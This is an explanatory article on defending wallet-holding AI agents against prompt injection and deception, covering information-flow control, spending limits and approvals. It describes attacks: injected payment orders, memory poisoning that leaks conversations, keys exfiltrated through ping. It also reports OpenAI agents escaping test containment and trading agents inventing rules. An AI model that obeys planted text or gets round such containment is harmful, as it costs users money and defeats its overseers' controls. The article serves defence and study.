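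Using different models spreads the risk less than an operator might expect, because attacks that worked on the most resistant model often worked on the others too. Suspending the agents quickly can help more. If they read the text over several weeks and the operator suspends all of them after the first theft, most of the money is safe. But an attacker can leave the operator less time to react by sending the text to every wallet at once as a transaction message.

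## Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

Anyone who gives an agent a wallet has to expect the model to sometimes follow or believe a stranger's text, however well it was trained. Information-flow control limits the damage by setting rules on which data may influence which actions. Ordinary software outside the model enforces these rules. It tracks only where text came from and doesn't judge what it means, so it treats a stranger's orders, forged records and lies the same way.

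### Labels that follow the data

The rules are much older than language models. In 1973, Bell and LaPadula published a scheme to stop secrets from reaching people who weren't cleared to see them. Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) applied a similar scheme to integrity, meaning how far a system may rely on its data. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) summarize Biba's principle that low-integrity data should not influence actions that require higher-integrity data.

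An agent's software can apply the principle in three steps:

1. It labels each piece of data on arrival, for example as trusted if it is the user's request and as untrusted if it is an ENS description.
2. When the agent derives something new from the data, the software gives the result the lowest label among its sources.
3. Before a sensitive action, such as a payment, the software checks the labels on everything the action depends on.

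Write *I* = 1 for trusted data and *I* = 0 for untrusted data. A value *z* derived from *x* and *y* then gets

*I*(*z*) = min(*I*(*x*), *I*(*y*)),

and a sensitive action may go ahead only if every value it depends on has *I* = 1 or an endorsement for that use. A summary of Alice's description is therefore as untrusted as the description. Without this rule, an attacker could launder a text by getting a model to rephrase it.

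Two levels are often too few. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) also describes labels that list everyone who could have written a value. Combining two values combines their lists, so if the user wrote one value and Alice wrote the other, the result carries both names. These labels suit the test of authority well because the software can check whether each listed writer has authority over the action.

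### The check on a payment to alice.eth

Suppose again that a user asks an agent to send 100 USDC to alice.eth, and that the lookup tool returns the address record and the description as separately labeled fields.

| Value | Who wrote it | Label | What it may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action: one payment | The user | Trusted | What the agent does |
| Amount: 100 USDC | The user | Trusted | How much it sends |
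| Name: alice.eth | The user | Trusted | Which address record the tool looks up |
| Address record | The name's owner | Untrusted, endorsed as the recipient of this payment | Who receives the 100 USDC |
| Description | The name's owner or her profile service | Untrusted | Nothing |

When the model requests a payment, the software asks three questions before the wallet signs:

1. Did the user ask for this payment, and is it still outstanding?
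2. Do the amount and the token match the user's request?
3. Does the recipient come from the address record of the name the user gave?

If any answer is no, the software refuses the payment or asks the user.

Alice's order to send the whole balance and her false notice about a 90% charge both fail the second question, because either would change the amount to 1,000 USDC. The dishonest employee's notice about a new address and a forged address record inside the description both fail the third question, because the address comes from the description. The tool attaches the label to the whole field, and nothing typed in the field can change it. The check needs no list of suspicious phrases and works even if the model treats all of the text as true.

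To answer the second question, the software compares the amount itself as well as its label. A label shows that an amount came from trusted text, but a model can misread that text. If it turned 100 into 1,000 without any attack, the wrong amount would still carry a trusted label. The user can avoid this by typing the amount into a form, which gives the software a number to compare with the model's.

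### A correct payment to the wrong name

Suppose a stranger on a forum has told the user that Alice's payment name is alice-pays.eth, which the stranger owns. The user types the name into her request, and the software labels it as trusted because she wrote it. Her request also endorses the name's address record. All three answers are yes, and the stranger gets the 100 USDC.

If the agent itself had found the name on the forum, the label would have shown its origin and the check would have stopped the payment. The label disappears when a person reads the name and types it in, because software can't track what people have read. Information-flow control protects the user's decision, even when someone tricked her into making it.

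A thief who steals the key to the real alice.eth can also receive the payment, since the user's endorsement covers whatever address the record holds. The user could narrow the endorsement, for example by letting the agent pay alice.eth automatically only while the record holds the address she paid last time, and requiring it to ask her after any change. The agent would then ask her before paying the thief, but also whenever Alice changes her address for a good reason. For alice-pays.eth, the software could warn the user that she has never paid this name before.

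### CaMeL's two models

Labels alone would soon stop an agent from doing much. Anything in a model's context can affect its output, so the software has to give the output the least trusted label in the context. Once the model has read Alice's description, all its later tool requests are untrusted, including the payment that the user asked for. When Costa and colleagues added labels and checks to an ordinary GPT-4o agent, the share of AgentDojo banking tasks it completed fell from 98.8% to 37.5%.

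CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), avoids this by keeping untrusted data away from the model that plans. It builds on an idea that the programmer Simon Willison published in 2023: one model makes decisions and another reads what strangers wrote. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a governance proposal and wants it sent to her colleague Bob. Girrens and Wang describe CaMeL's parts, which would handle the request like this:

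1. The planning model receives the request but not the proposal. It writes a short program that fetches the proposal, gets a summary and sends the summary to Bob.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the proposal, stores it in a variable, and records where the text came from and who may receive it.
3. A second model reads the proposal and writes the summary. It has no tools, so an order in the proposal can't make it send anything.
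4. The interpreter stores the summary with the same record of its origin.
5. Before sending the summary, the interpreter checks the policy for the sending tool. The user named Bob, and he may receive the text, so the message goes out.

If the proposal's author includes an order to send money to his address, the planning model never reads it, so the program contains no payment. The agent can also summarise free text, which an agent limited to typed values can't do. But the author can still get the second model to write a false summary, which Bob will receive.

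The policies can be quite specific. For alice.eth, a developer could require the recipient's address to come from the address record of the name in the request. However, Girrens and Wang point out that this flexibility makes security depend on the developer writing a correct and complete policy for each tool.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) explains that, with the right labels and policies, systems of this kind provably stop untrusted data from influencing sensitive actions. This is a stronger claim than a low attack success rate because it doesn't depend on which attacks were tested. The paper reports that these systems complete up to 30% fewer tasks on AgentDojo, citing the work on CaMeL and on Microsoft's FIDES together. The loss can be larger, as it was with the strict tracking that stopped Choi and colleagues' forged records.

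### FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planning model read more than CaMeL does. It shows the model trusted fields as they are and puts only the untrusted ones in variables. The model can pass a variable to a tool without reading it, query a second model about its contents, or open it and read it. If the model opens a variable, its context becomes untrusted and the software blocks most sensitive actions from then on.

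Each part of a tool request can have its own policy. For a tool that sends messages, the decision to send and the recipient must come from trusted text, while the message itself may contain anything. A payment to alice.eth needs one more step, because the recipient's address comes from a stranger. If a developer labels the address record as trusted, the agent may use it for other sensitive actions. To restrict the record to setting the recipient of one payment, the developer would need a more detailed label, which the design allows.

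Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 tasks with an attacker who knew which tools the agent had. The attacker succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent. Hiding untrusted data in variables, without any checks, reduced that to 21. No attack succeeded with the checks on. These counts leave out cases that the researchers reclassified by hand, such as attacks that AgentDojo scored as successful even though the checks blocked the tool from running.

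The table shows the share of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking. All of them ran on GPT-4o.

| Agent | Workplace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES regained some of the task completions lost to the checks but still completed only about half of the banking tasks. Some failures occurred because GPT-4o confused variable names or opened variables unnecessarily. With OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Better models won't fix the other failures, because the checks were working as intended. Many of the banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the checks are meant to prevent.

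Microsoft has since released FIDES as part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Developers therefore don't have to write the tracking software themselves, but they still have to choose the labels and policies.

### SPA and data from earlier requests

A saved value can outlast the session in which the software labelled it. In Girrens and Wang's example, an agent retrieves an invoice on Monday and saves its details, including an attacker's account number. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". If the label has been lost, the attacker's account number looks like something the agent already knows.

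SPA saves each value with a label that records whether it is trusted. When the agent later needs a saved value, the planning model receives only a description of it, such as that it is an invoice from a certain company, and writes a complete plan before any tool runs. Software then follows the labels through the whole plan, including both branches of every condition. If an untrusted value would reach a tool that requires trusted input, the software rejects the plan and the agent does nothing. The model can't revise a rejected plan, because an attacker could use repeated tries to find one that passes.

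The researchers tested SPA on AgentDojo and on a version in which they split each task into two to five requests. They used a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, and made 949 attack runs on the original tasks for each arrangement.

| Test | Label checks | Tasks completed without attack | Attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
| Single request | On | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Several requests | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
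| Several requests | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

In two of the successes in the last row, SPA had already rejected the plan, so the true rate there is probably close to zero.

The label checks prevented only four successful attacks in 949 runs and reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half, but most of the attacks were instructions, which planning before reading already stops. The checks matter more for attacks like the false account number, where the plan is right but a value in it is wrong. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their test hardly covers attacks stored in memory until a later request. They also didn't run an ordinary agent for comparison, so the low attack success rates may be partly due to the model's own resistance.

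SPA would probably reject the payment to alice.eth because the address comes from a stranger, and SPA's check fails if any input to a payment is untrusted. The operator could declare the lookup tool's output trusted, but if the tool also returns the description, the description becomes trusted too. Girrens and Wang list limited endorsement and separate rules for each input as future work. A payment agent needs both, since almost every recipient's address comes from somebody else.

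The results for FIDES and SPA aren't directly comparable because the researchers used different models and policies. In testing, both systems stopped nearly every attack but failed many ordinary tasks that required the agent to act on outside data.

### When the data has to decide

That loss is the main objection to information-flow control. People use agents partly because they don't know in advance what needs doing, and an agent that isn't allowed to act on what it reads can't respond to what it finds.

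Costa and colleagues call the difficult tasks data-dependent, meaning that no single sequence of actions completes them for every possible value of the data. All other tasks are data-independent. Paying alice.eth is data-independent because the agent looks up the address and pays it, whatever the address is. Installing software by following a repository's README is data-dependent because the steps are in the README. The researchers classify 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks as data-dependent, compared with 10% of its travel tasks and 5% of its workplace tasks.

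An agent that follows a fixed plan can still let strangers choose who gets the user's money. For example, the plan might be to fetch translators' ratings from an ERC-8004 registry, sort them and hire the translator with the highest rating. The steps stay the same, but anyone who can open enough accounts can write the ratings that determine who is hired.

In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 78 papers published up to October 2025, 41 of which propose defences. They found that researchers had largely overlooked tasks where the agent must use what it reads to decide what to do. Most benchmarks they examined use tasks that the user's request specifies completely. A defence that ignores everything else the agent reads does well on these, but would make many real agents useless.

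The survey's own benchmark, AgentPI, contains five kinds of task in which the agent has permission to act on what it finds, such as the settings in a configuration file. The researchers tested eight defences, and none combined good security with explainable decisions, a high completion rate and short delays. Some defences that controlled the agent's actions cost up to three times as much to run as an unprotected agent, while others refused tasks so early that the agent was of little use. Text filters were cheap but failed against more sophisticated attacks. The test didn't include systems published later, such as SPA.

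### Ways to let data decide

One response is endorsement, where the software can raise a text's label after the user reads the text and decides to rely on it. Kolluri and colleagues added this to FIDES in a system called PRUDENTIA, which also tells the planning model about the labels and policies so that it can avoid breaking the policies. In their example, an email lists ten jobs, and the user could approve each action as it comes up or endorse the email once and let the agent do all ten.

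Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to information-flow control. In those comparisons, the protected agent got no human help, but the unprotected one could take any action, as if a person had approved each one. Many real agents ask before sensitive actions. With no approvals given, an ordinary agent that had to ask before every sensitive action completed 24.3% of AgentDojo's tasks with OpenAI's o3-mini. FIDES completed 50.1% and PRUDENTIA 59.1%, because the labels showed that many actions didn't need approval.

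For a wallet agent, this is a strong argument, since few people would let it make payments unchecked. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 73.2% of tasks and needed about 19 approvals or endorsements in total, while FIDES completed 75.7% and needed about 37. People who get many approval requests tend to stop reading them, so halving the number could also lead them to answer each one more carefully.

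However, the experiment had no human participants; Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would approve every harmless request and stop every attack. Endorsing a text also demands more of the user than approving individual actions, because the endorsement covers everything in it. If the email has an eleventh job hidden in white letters on a white background, the user endorses that job too. She would at least see it if she approved actions one at a time.

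Another defense is to narrow the task so that untrusted data can influence only which outcome the agent picks from a set the user or developer has already accepted. FIDES can require the second model to answer a question with yes or no, or with an item from a fixed list. A choice among *n* items carries at most log₂ *n* bits of information. If the user approves eight translators in advance and the agent picks one by its ratings, fake reviews can influence at most three bits. They can lead the agent to pick the worst of the eight, but not someone outside the list. But the agent can no longer find a good translator the user hasn't heard of, which may have been the reason for searching the registry.

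An agent can sometimes narrow a task by reading less. In one of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the agent must change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. In the test of FIDES, the agent read only the amounts and dates, which counted as trusted, and not the descriptions that strangers had written. So it still had permission to change the password when it found an unusually large payment. It would have missed a fraudulent payment of an ordinary amount.

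The user can also make the choice herself. The agent might list three translators with their prices and ratings and let her pick one. Her answer has authority over the payment, so the software can let it go ahead. But if fake reviews put all three on the list, she is in much the same position as the user who believed the forum. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing her labels that identify the source of each piece of information, since an attacker can't change them. If she checked the labels, she could see that all the ratings came from new accounts.

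None of these responses suits every task. For small purchases, it may be enough for the agent to pick from an approved list. It can usually hold a large payment until the user approves it. When an agent has to follow a stranger's installation instructions, someone has to endorse them or run them where they can do little harm.

### Treating the model as untrusted

CaMeL and FIDES treat the data as untrusted but rely on the planning model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, Gray Swan AI and several universities, argues that designers should treat the model as untrusted too. An operating system limits which files each program may open, and enforces those limits itself, because any program could be harmful. The paper proposes the same arrangement for agents, with software outside the model that checks every sensitive action against an explicit policy.

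The researchers conjecture that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on a model telling instructions from data. Their proposal doesn't depend on this conjecture, because a model can also misread a request or pursue a goal nobody gave it, and a check on its actions works the same way whatever caused them. Microsoft's similar rule of thumb for designers is that whatever an agent can do for its user, it can also do by mistake or on an attacker's orders.

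The paper supports its argument by analysing eleven attacks on real products. In one, an attacker used a document or website to plant instructions in the memory of ChatGPT's Mac app. The app then sent the attacker all of the user's later conversations by requesting an invisible image whose web address contained the text. A rule against saving a stranger's words as the user's preferences would have blocked the first step, and one against contacting unknown servers would have blocked the leak.

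In another attack, instructions hidden in a code file told Claude Code to read secret keys and include them in a computer name passed to ping, a command that tests whether another computer responds. Claude Code asked for approval before running most commands that could send data to unknown servers, but it allowed ping without asking. Ping looks up a computer's name on the internet before contacting it, so the attacker's server received the name containing the keys.

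The paper's table marks all eleven attacks as failures to control the flow of information and six as cases where the agent also had more access than it needed. In three, the system did not properly check some requests. In two, attackers changed something the system relied on for security, such as a settings file. Two others depended on a human weakness, or on an agent falling for a trick designed for humans.

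The paper's analysis is useful as a diagnosis but weaker as evidence that the remedies would work, because the researchers explain after the fact which principle each attack broke and didn't build the defences and test them against the attacks. Ten of the eleven attacks come from one security researcher, Johann Rehberger, whose blog is listed among the paper's affiliations. None involved a blockchain. For several attacks, the paper describes the necessary defence as an open problem, because nobody yet knows how to turn a request in ordinary language into a reliable policy or how to track data precisely through a model.

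A request to pay a named person avoids much of that difficulty, because software can check the model's output against the action, amount and name in the request. A request to "look after my savings" has no such definite details to check against.

The paper also considers the objection that a capable enough agent will break out of any software meant to contain it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got past such restrictions during internal tests and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had blocked direct connections to the internet but let the agents fetch code packages through a shared service. The agents used that service to make other requests and exchange messages with agents that were supposed to be isolated from them.

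*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the escape to missing checks on the shared service and denies that the escape proves containment impossible. That is a fair reading of one incident, but the incident also shows how easily a well-resourced company can overlook a route. A wallet agent can have similar gaps. If the three questions about alice.eth apply only to the token-sending tool, an agent that also has an exchange tool could still lose the money in a bad trade. The software has to check every request that can lead to a signature.

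## Limiting what a deceived agent can spend or sign

Information-flow control fails if a developer overlooks a tool or a user endorses the wrong name, so the owner of an agent's wallet should also limit in advance how much a deceived agent can lose. The usual way to do this is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its job requires. An agent that reports balances needs no key, and an agent that pays Alice once a month doesn't need access to the user's savings.

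### How much authority to give

*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works, sorts the ways of connecting an agent to a blockchain into five patterns. The table's last column applies each pattern to the wallet with 1,000 USDC.

| Pattern | What the agent does | What a deceived agent can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only analytics | Reads data and reports on it | Bad advice, which the user may follow |
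| Simulation and intent generation | Prepares a transaction for someone else to sign | A bad proposal, which the signer may refuse |
| Delegated execution | Acts within permissions the owner has granted | Any loss the permissions allow |
| Autonomous signing | Signs with a key it can use freely | The loss of all 1,000 USDC |
| Multi-agent workflows | Shares the work with other agents | A loss through another agent that relies on its report |

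As Algithami points out, a key for an ordinary web service usually covers a few tasks, and the service can cancel it. An ordinary Ethereum account has a single key, so an owner who shares it with an agent gives the agent full control of the account.

Accounts run by a smart contract, under standards such as ERC-4337, can have several keys with different powers. The owner can keep a key with full power and give the agent one that can only make small payments. If something goes wrong, she can cancel the agent's key without moving her money.

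### Who enforces the limit

How well a limit works depends on what enforces it. An instruction in the prompt to spend at most 100 USDC a day is the weakest kind, since a model deceived by Alice's notice about a 90% charge may exceed it. A check in the agent's own software works even if the model is deceived, but an attacker may get the agent to change the check's settings or use a tool that the check doesn't cover.

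A separate signing service is stronger because it holds the key and signs only requests that meet its rules. The owner has to trust the company that runs the service, but not the agent. A smart-contract wallet is stronger still, because the computers on the blockchain enforce its rules, so a forbidden payment fails no matter which program submits it.

| Limit | What can enforce it outside the agent's software | What a deceived agent can still do |
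|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Nothing has to, since the agent has no key | Give bad advice |
| Separate wallet with a small balance | The ledger | Lose that balance |
| Permitted recipients | Contract wallet or signing service | Overpay someone on the list |
| Permitted contracts | Contract wallet or signing service | Make bad trades through them |
| Maximum per payment | Contract wallet or signing service | Make many payments |
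| Maximum per day | Contract wallet or signing service | Lose that amount every day until someone notices |
| Delay before large payments | Contract wallet or signing service | Lose the money if nobody cancels in time |
| Expiry or revocation of the key | Contract wallet or signing service | Spend until then |

Token contracts also let an owner approve another address to take tokens later, up to an allowance. An approval moves no tokens, so a daily limit that counts only transfers would let the agent approve an attacker to take all 1,000 USDC. Some tokens accept a signed message in place of the approval transaction, so the wallet has to restrict what the agent can sign as well as what it can send.

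DigitalMoneyBox's *Ethereum Proposal Targets Safer AI-Agent Wallets With Asset-Level Spending Limits* describes an early proposal under which the token contract itself would enforce caps, expiry dates and revocation for delegated spending. Every transfer of a token goes through its contract, so these limits could block transfers that a wallet fails to stop, but only for tokens that adopt them.

*AESP* (2026) proposes a protocol for payments between agents. Software checks the price and currency against the user's policy before signing, and it can use a different key for each transaction. The policy check can stop a deceived agent from overspending. The separate keys limit the damage if someone steals one, but they don't stop a deceived agent from signing the wrong payment.

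### Three days at 100 USDC a day

Suppose a contract wallet holds 1,000 USDC and lets the agent spend at most 100 in any 24 hours. With a balance *B*, a daily limit *L* and *d* days before the owner discovers the theft and revokes the agent's key, the most she can lose is

min(*B*, *Ld*) = min(1,000, 100 × 3) = 300 USDC.

Without the limit, a single payment could take all 1,000 USDC. If the allowance resets at midnight instead, a thief who starts late on Monday evening can take four days' allowances, or 400 USDC, within 72 hours.

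Discovering the theft sooner reduces the loss as effectively as lowering the limit. If the owner's phone alerts her to every payment and she revokes the key within an hour, she loses at most 100 USDC. A lower limit would interrupt more honest payments, because she would have to approve the larger ones herself.

These limits cap each owner's loss but not the attacker's total earnings, since someone who takes $3 from each of 10,000 agents still gets $30,000. The payment requested on the fake documentation page that Zscaler found was just $3, so a spending limit that allows real $3 purchases would allow it too. A list of permitted recipients would stop the payment, but a short list doesn't work for an agent that buys from new sellers.

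A wallet company that sees thousands of small payments to the same address could warn its users. The attacker can make the pattern harder to spot by using a new address for each victim. Each victim also loses too little to spend much time investigating.

### Agents that traded real money

In *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe how several of these limits worked in practice. Their company, DX Research Group, ran a 21-day trading event on the blockchain Base. Users put real ether into 3,505 vaults, each a smart contract holding one user's money. For each vault, an agent running the open model Qwen3-235B traded 12 "memecoins", tokens created mainly as jokes. The software queried the model 12 to 15 times an hour, and each time the model had to buy, sell or do nothing. Together the agents traded about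 $20 million.

For each query, the software filled in a template with prices, trading volumes and holder counts it had collected from the blockchain, along with the vault's holdings, the agent's recent decisions and the owner's settings. The settings were five sliders and some written strategies, which were also public on-chain data. The template included an instruction that only the current strategies were binding. An agent could reasonably follow these on-chain strategies because the vault's owner had written them for that purpose.

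The organisers fixed the list of tokens at the start, so strangers could add little free text and the event didn't test prompt injection. But even a short name can influence a model. In a separate test of 18,560 model calls, the company swapped token names while using the same kind of market data. The models chose tokens named after animals more often than others, but cited the market data in their explanations.

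The strongest control was the agent's role in the vault contract, which let it swap tokens but not withdraw money, change the owner's settings or call any other contract. Separate software checked each proposed trade before submitting it, including whether the token was valid and the balance was sufficient. Owners also set limits that the model couldn't override on trade size and slippage, the difference between the expected price and the price the trade gets.

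An agent that can't withdraw money can still waste it. Each swap cost 2.3% in fees, so if an owner let the agent trade the whole balance at once, 30 swaps in a row would leave

0.977³⁰ ≈ 50%

of the money, before any change in prices. At 12 to 15 queries an hour, that takes two to two and a half hours. The rules against trading too often were in the prompt, where a deceived model might ignore them. A cap on the number of swaps per day, enforced by the contract, would have been safer.

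The failures that Barton and colleagues measured were misreadings with no attacker involved. They found most of them in tests before the event.

| Failure | Before the fix | After the fix | What they changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent justified a sale with a rule it had invented | 57% of sales | 3% | Told the model not to invent rules or treat past decisions as rules |
| The agent declined to trade mainly because of fees | 32.5% of decisions not to trade | Under 10% | Mentioned fees together with typical price movements |
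| The agent misunderstood a payout to holders of an eliminated token | 42.9% of money invested | 78.0% | Explained the payout before the fall in price |

A spending limit would have stopped none of these, because the trades themselves were valid. A number in a prompt is also a poor limit. In the tests, when the prompt said to allocate "up to 33%" to a token, the model treated 33% as a target, and some agents kept trading to return to it.

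During the event, 99.9% of the transactions that passed the checks and went to the blockchain settled successfully. That figure excludes transactions the checks rejected and doesn't measure whether the trades were good. Among the 87 owners who set up their agents carefully and never used the chat, 41% finished in profit, the highest share of any active group. The company evaluated its own system, mostly from internal logs, although the trades are public.

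The agents also tended to act together. On the third day, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought a token called FEET within one hour. The agents didn't communicate, but each purchase raised the volume and momentum figures that the others read. Barton and colleagues don't identify a single cause, but they think the shared model, prompt and data probably amplified the rush. Someone might be able to start a similar rush by buying a token to inflate its volume and momentum figures, and a spending limit on each vault wouldn't restrict the vaults' combined spending.

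### Simulating a transaction

Before signing, a wallet can run a transaction on a copy of the ledger's current state and list what would change. For the payment to Alice, this simulation should show 100 USDC moving from the user's balance to hers. Simulation is more useful for unfamiliar contracts, where it can reveal that a supposed purchase would also give someone an unlimited allowance. The result comes from running the transaction itself, so a false description can't change it.

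The ledger may change before the real transaction runs. As Algithami explains, pending transactions are publicly visible, and other traders can profit by placing theirs first. A contract may also behave differently when its stored data changes. For a swap, the wallet can set a minimum amount to receive, so that the trade fails if it would return less.

A simulation also can't show whether the recipient is the person the user meant to pay. A transfer of 100 USDC to the dishonest employee who planted the notice about a new address would succeed in simulation.

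Some checks described as simulation do much less. In the forum discussion of *ERC-8265*, a proposed standard for transactions awaiting a signature, Merlini Ferrão describes a check in his own system that estimates the gas a transaction would use and stops if the transaction would fail. This saves users the fee on a failed trade, but a theft that would succeed passes the check. If the estimation service is unavailable, the wallet opens anyway.

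### Asking a person to approve

Merlini Ferrão's system also asks the owner for approval. In a test in May 2026, it worked like this:

1. The agent proposed swapping 0.005 ether for 10.608 USDC, and the software displayed the proposal.
2. The owner approved it by signing a message with her own wallet. The request would have expired after five minutes.
3. The software fetched new transaction data for the same swap, because the price might have moved, and estimated the gas.
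4. The owner's wallet opened, and she signed the transaction. She received 10.583 USDC.

Approval is no safeguard if the agent itself can grant it.

An earlier version of the software reported "declined" both when the owner refused and when she didn't answer in time. The agent therefore sometimes repeated a request she had already refused, and people may eventually approve a repeated request just to stop being asked. The new version reports the two cases separately and tells the agent to stop after a refusal.

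Fetching new data can make the final transaction differ from the proposal. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a stricter method for payments, which ties the approval to a hash of details such as the payer, recipient, amount, fees and expiry. Any material change then requires a new approval. This suits a fixed payment, such as exactly 100 USDC to Alice. For a swap, approving a minimum amount to receive is more practical because the price can move every few seconds.

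### What the reviewer needs to see

A raw Ethereum transaction is mostly hexadecimal digits, which few people can check. *ERC-8265* (Diamond, 2026) proposes a common format for passing an unsigned transaction to a wallet with the information needed to review it. The format, originally called PreparedTransaction, was still a draft in June 2026.

| What the wallet can show | For the payment to alice.eth | What it can expose |
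|---|---|---|
| Contract calls | A transfer in the USDC contract | An approval in place of a payment |
| Token movements | 100 USDC from the user to Alice | A wrong amount or a second payment |
| Other parties | Alice's full address, her name and the source of the name | A stranger's address with a familiar name |
| Expiry | Five minutes from now | A transaction based on old information |
| Risk warnings | None | A lookalike address or an unlimited allowance |

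The agent can fill in much of this, so the wallet has to check it. A deceived agent might attach the description "Pay Alice 100 USDC" to a transaction that sends 1,000 USDC to the employee. Diamond therefore requires wallets to apply their limits to the contract calls, not the description. A wallet that displays the agent's description without decoding the calls gives little protection.

The format also records whether a name came from the user's contacts, a directory, recent payments or an unverified source. If an agent claims that a name is in the user's contacts, the wallet must check this before displaying the name as a contact. The employee's address might then appear as "alice.eth, unverified", while Alice's real address appears under the name the user saved for her. This helps only if the user has saved Alice's address and notices the difference.

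The format has no separate field for the user's original request, so a reviewer has to remember whether she asked for 100 USDC or 1,000. Algithami proposes a standard statement of the user's goal. A wallet could display this statement next to the transaction, and software could compare the transaction with it.

### A valid signature on a bad purchase

AP2, Google's protocol for purchases by agents, already keeps a signed statement of the request. The user signs what she wants to buy, the merchant signs the cart, and the user's payment service signs the authorisation to pay. Anyone can check the signatures to confirm that nobody altered these records. But Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) point out in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* that the signatures don't establish whether the agent chose the cart for good reasons. Likewise, the transfer from Grok's wallet had a valid signature,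 which didn't establish that the agent had good reasons to make it.

The researchers placed text in product descriptions to mislead AP2's sample shopping agent. They tried three attacks on its small Gemini models.

| What the text makes the agent do | Attack success rate | Attempts | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up another user's payment methods | 90% | 50 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
| Put an extra item, changed price or wrong payee in the cart | 56% | 50 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
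| Choose a more expensive product because of a false claim | 73.3% | 90 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |

The attacks on payment methods and carts use instructions, and the success rates are for wording that the researchers refined over three rounds. The attack on product choice uses only a false claim, for example that the cheaper product has been discontinued. It succeeded in at least 23% of attempts on each of the 17 Google models tested and in 41% on GPT-5.5, but in only 1.2% on Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 often checked the claim with the merchant or suggested another product, so a model can learn to be more careful.

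AP2's security document calls preventing prompt injection "infeasible" and relies instead on constraints that the signed records can contain, such as a list of permitted payees or a maximum price. The protocol's sample agent for user-confirmed purchases leaves these constraints empty.

Louck and colleagues used the results of testing false claims on 27 models to check what the constraints would have stopped. The list of payees rejected all 634 payments redirected to the attacker. A maximum set at the requested price rejected all 534 inflated prices. Neither stopped any of the 597 carts with an unrequested item, because the item didn't change the total. A tight maximum also rejected all 567 carts with a more expensive product, but a generous one let them through. A wallet with the same two limits would probably have the same gaps.

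### Checking the cart against the shop

To fill these gaps, the researchers built A-VIP, which adds three checks outside the model:

- The agent can no longer name the user whose payment methods it wants. The payment service identifies the user from the login session and returns a token that works once, for one cart and one merchant.
- Software records every product and price when the shop displays it. It rejects a cart with an item that wasn't displayed, a changed price, a wrong total or a different payee.
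- If the user gave no budget and the agent picks something more expensive than the cheapest suitable product, the software asks the user to confirm.

In testing, the checks on payment methods and carts stopped the instruction attacks without any false alarms. They work because those attacks leave a mismatch that software can find by comparing identities and adding up prices. But the cart check rejected none of the 68 carts in which a false claim had changed the agent's choice, because each contained a real product at its displayed price.

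The spending rule flagged all 68, which was guaranteed because every promoted product cost more than the cheapest suitable one. It would not flag a worse product promoted at the same price as the cheapest. The rule also interrupts some legitimate purchases. Of 24 legitimate requests for a more expensive product, it required confirmation for all 16 without a budget and none of the 8 with one.

Louck and colleagues argue that stating a budget removes unnecessary confirmation requests without reducing protection. This seems too optimistic, because a budget also removes the request when the attacker's product costs less than the budget. A user who allows $400 for shoes but would have been happy with a $250 pair could end up with a $349 pair without being asked to confirm it.

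When the rule requires the user's approval, she has to judge whether the more expensive product is worth it. The agent's explanation may only repeat the merchant's false claim, so she would need to check with another shop or the manufacturer.
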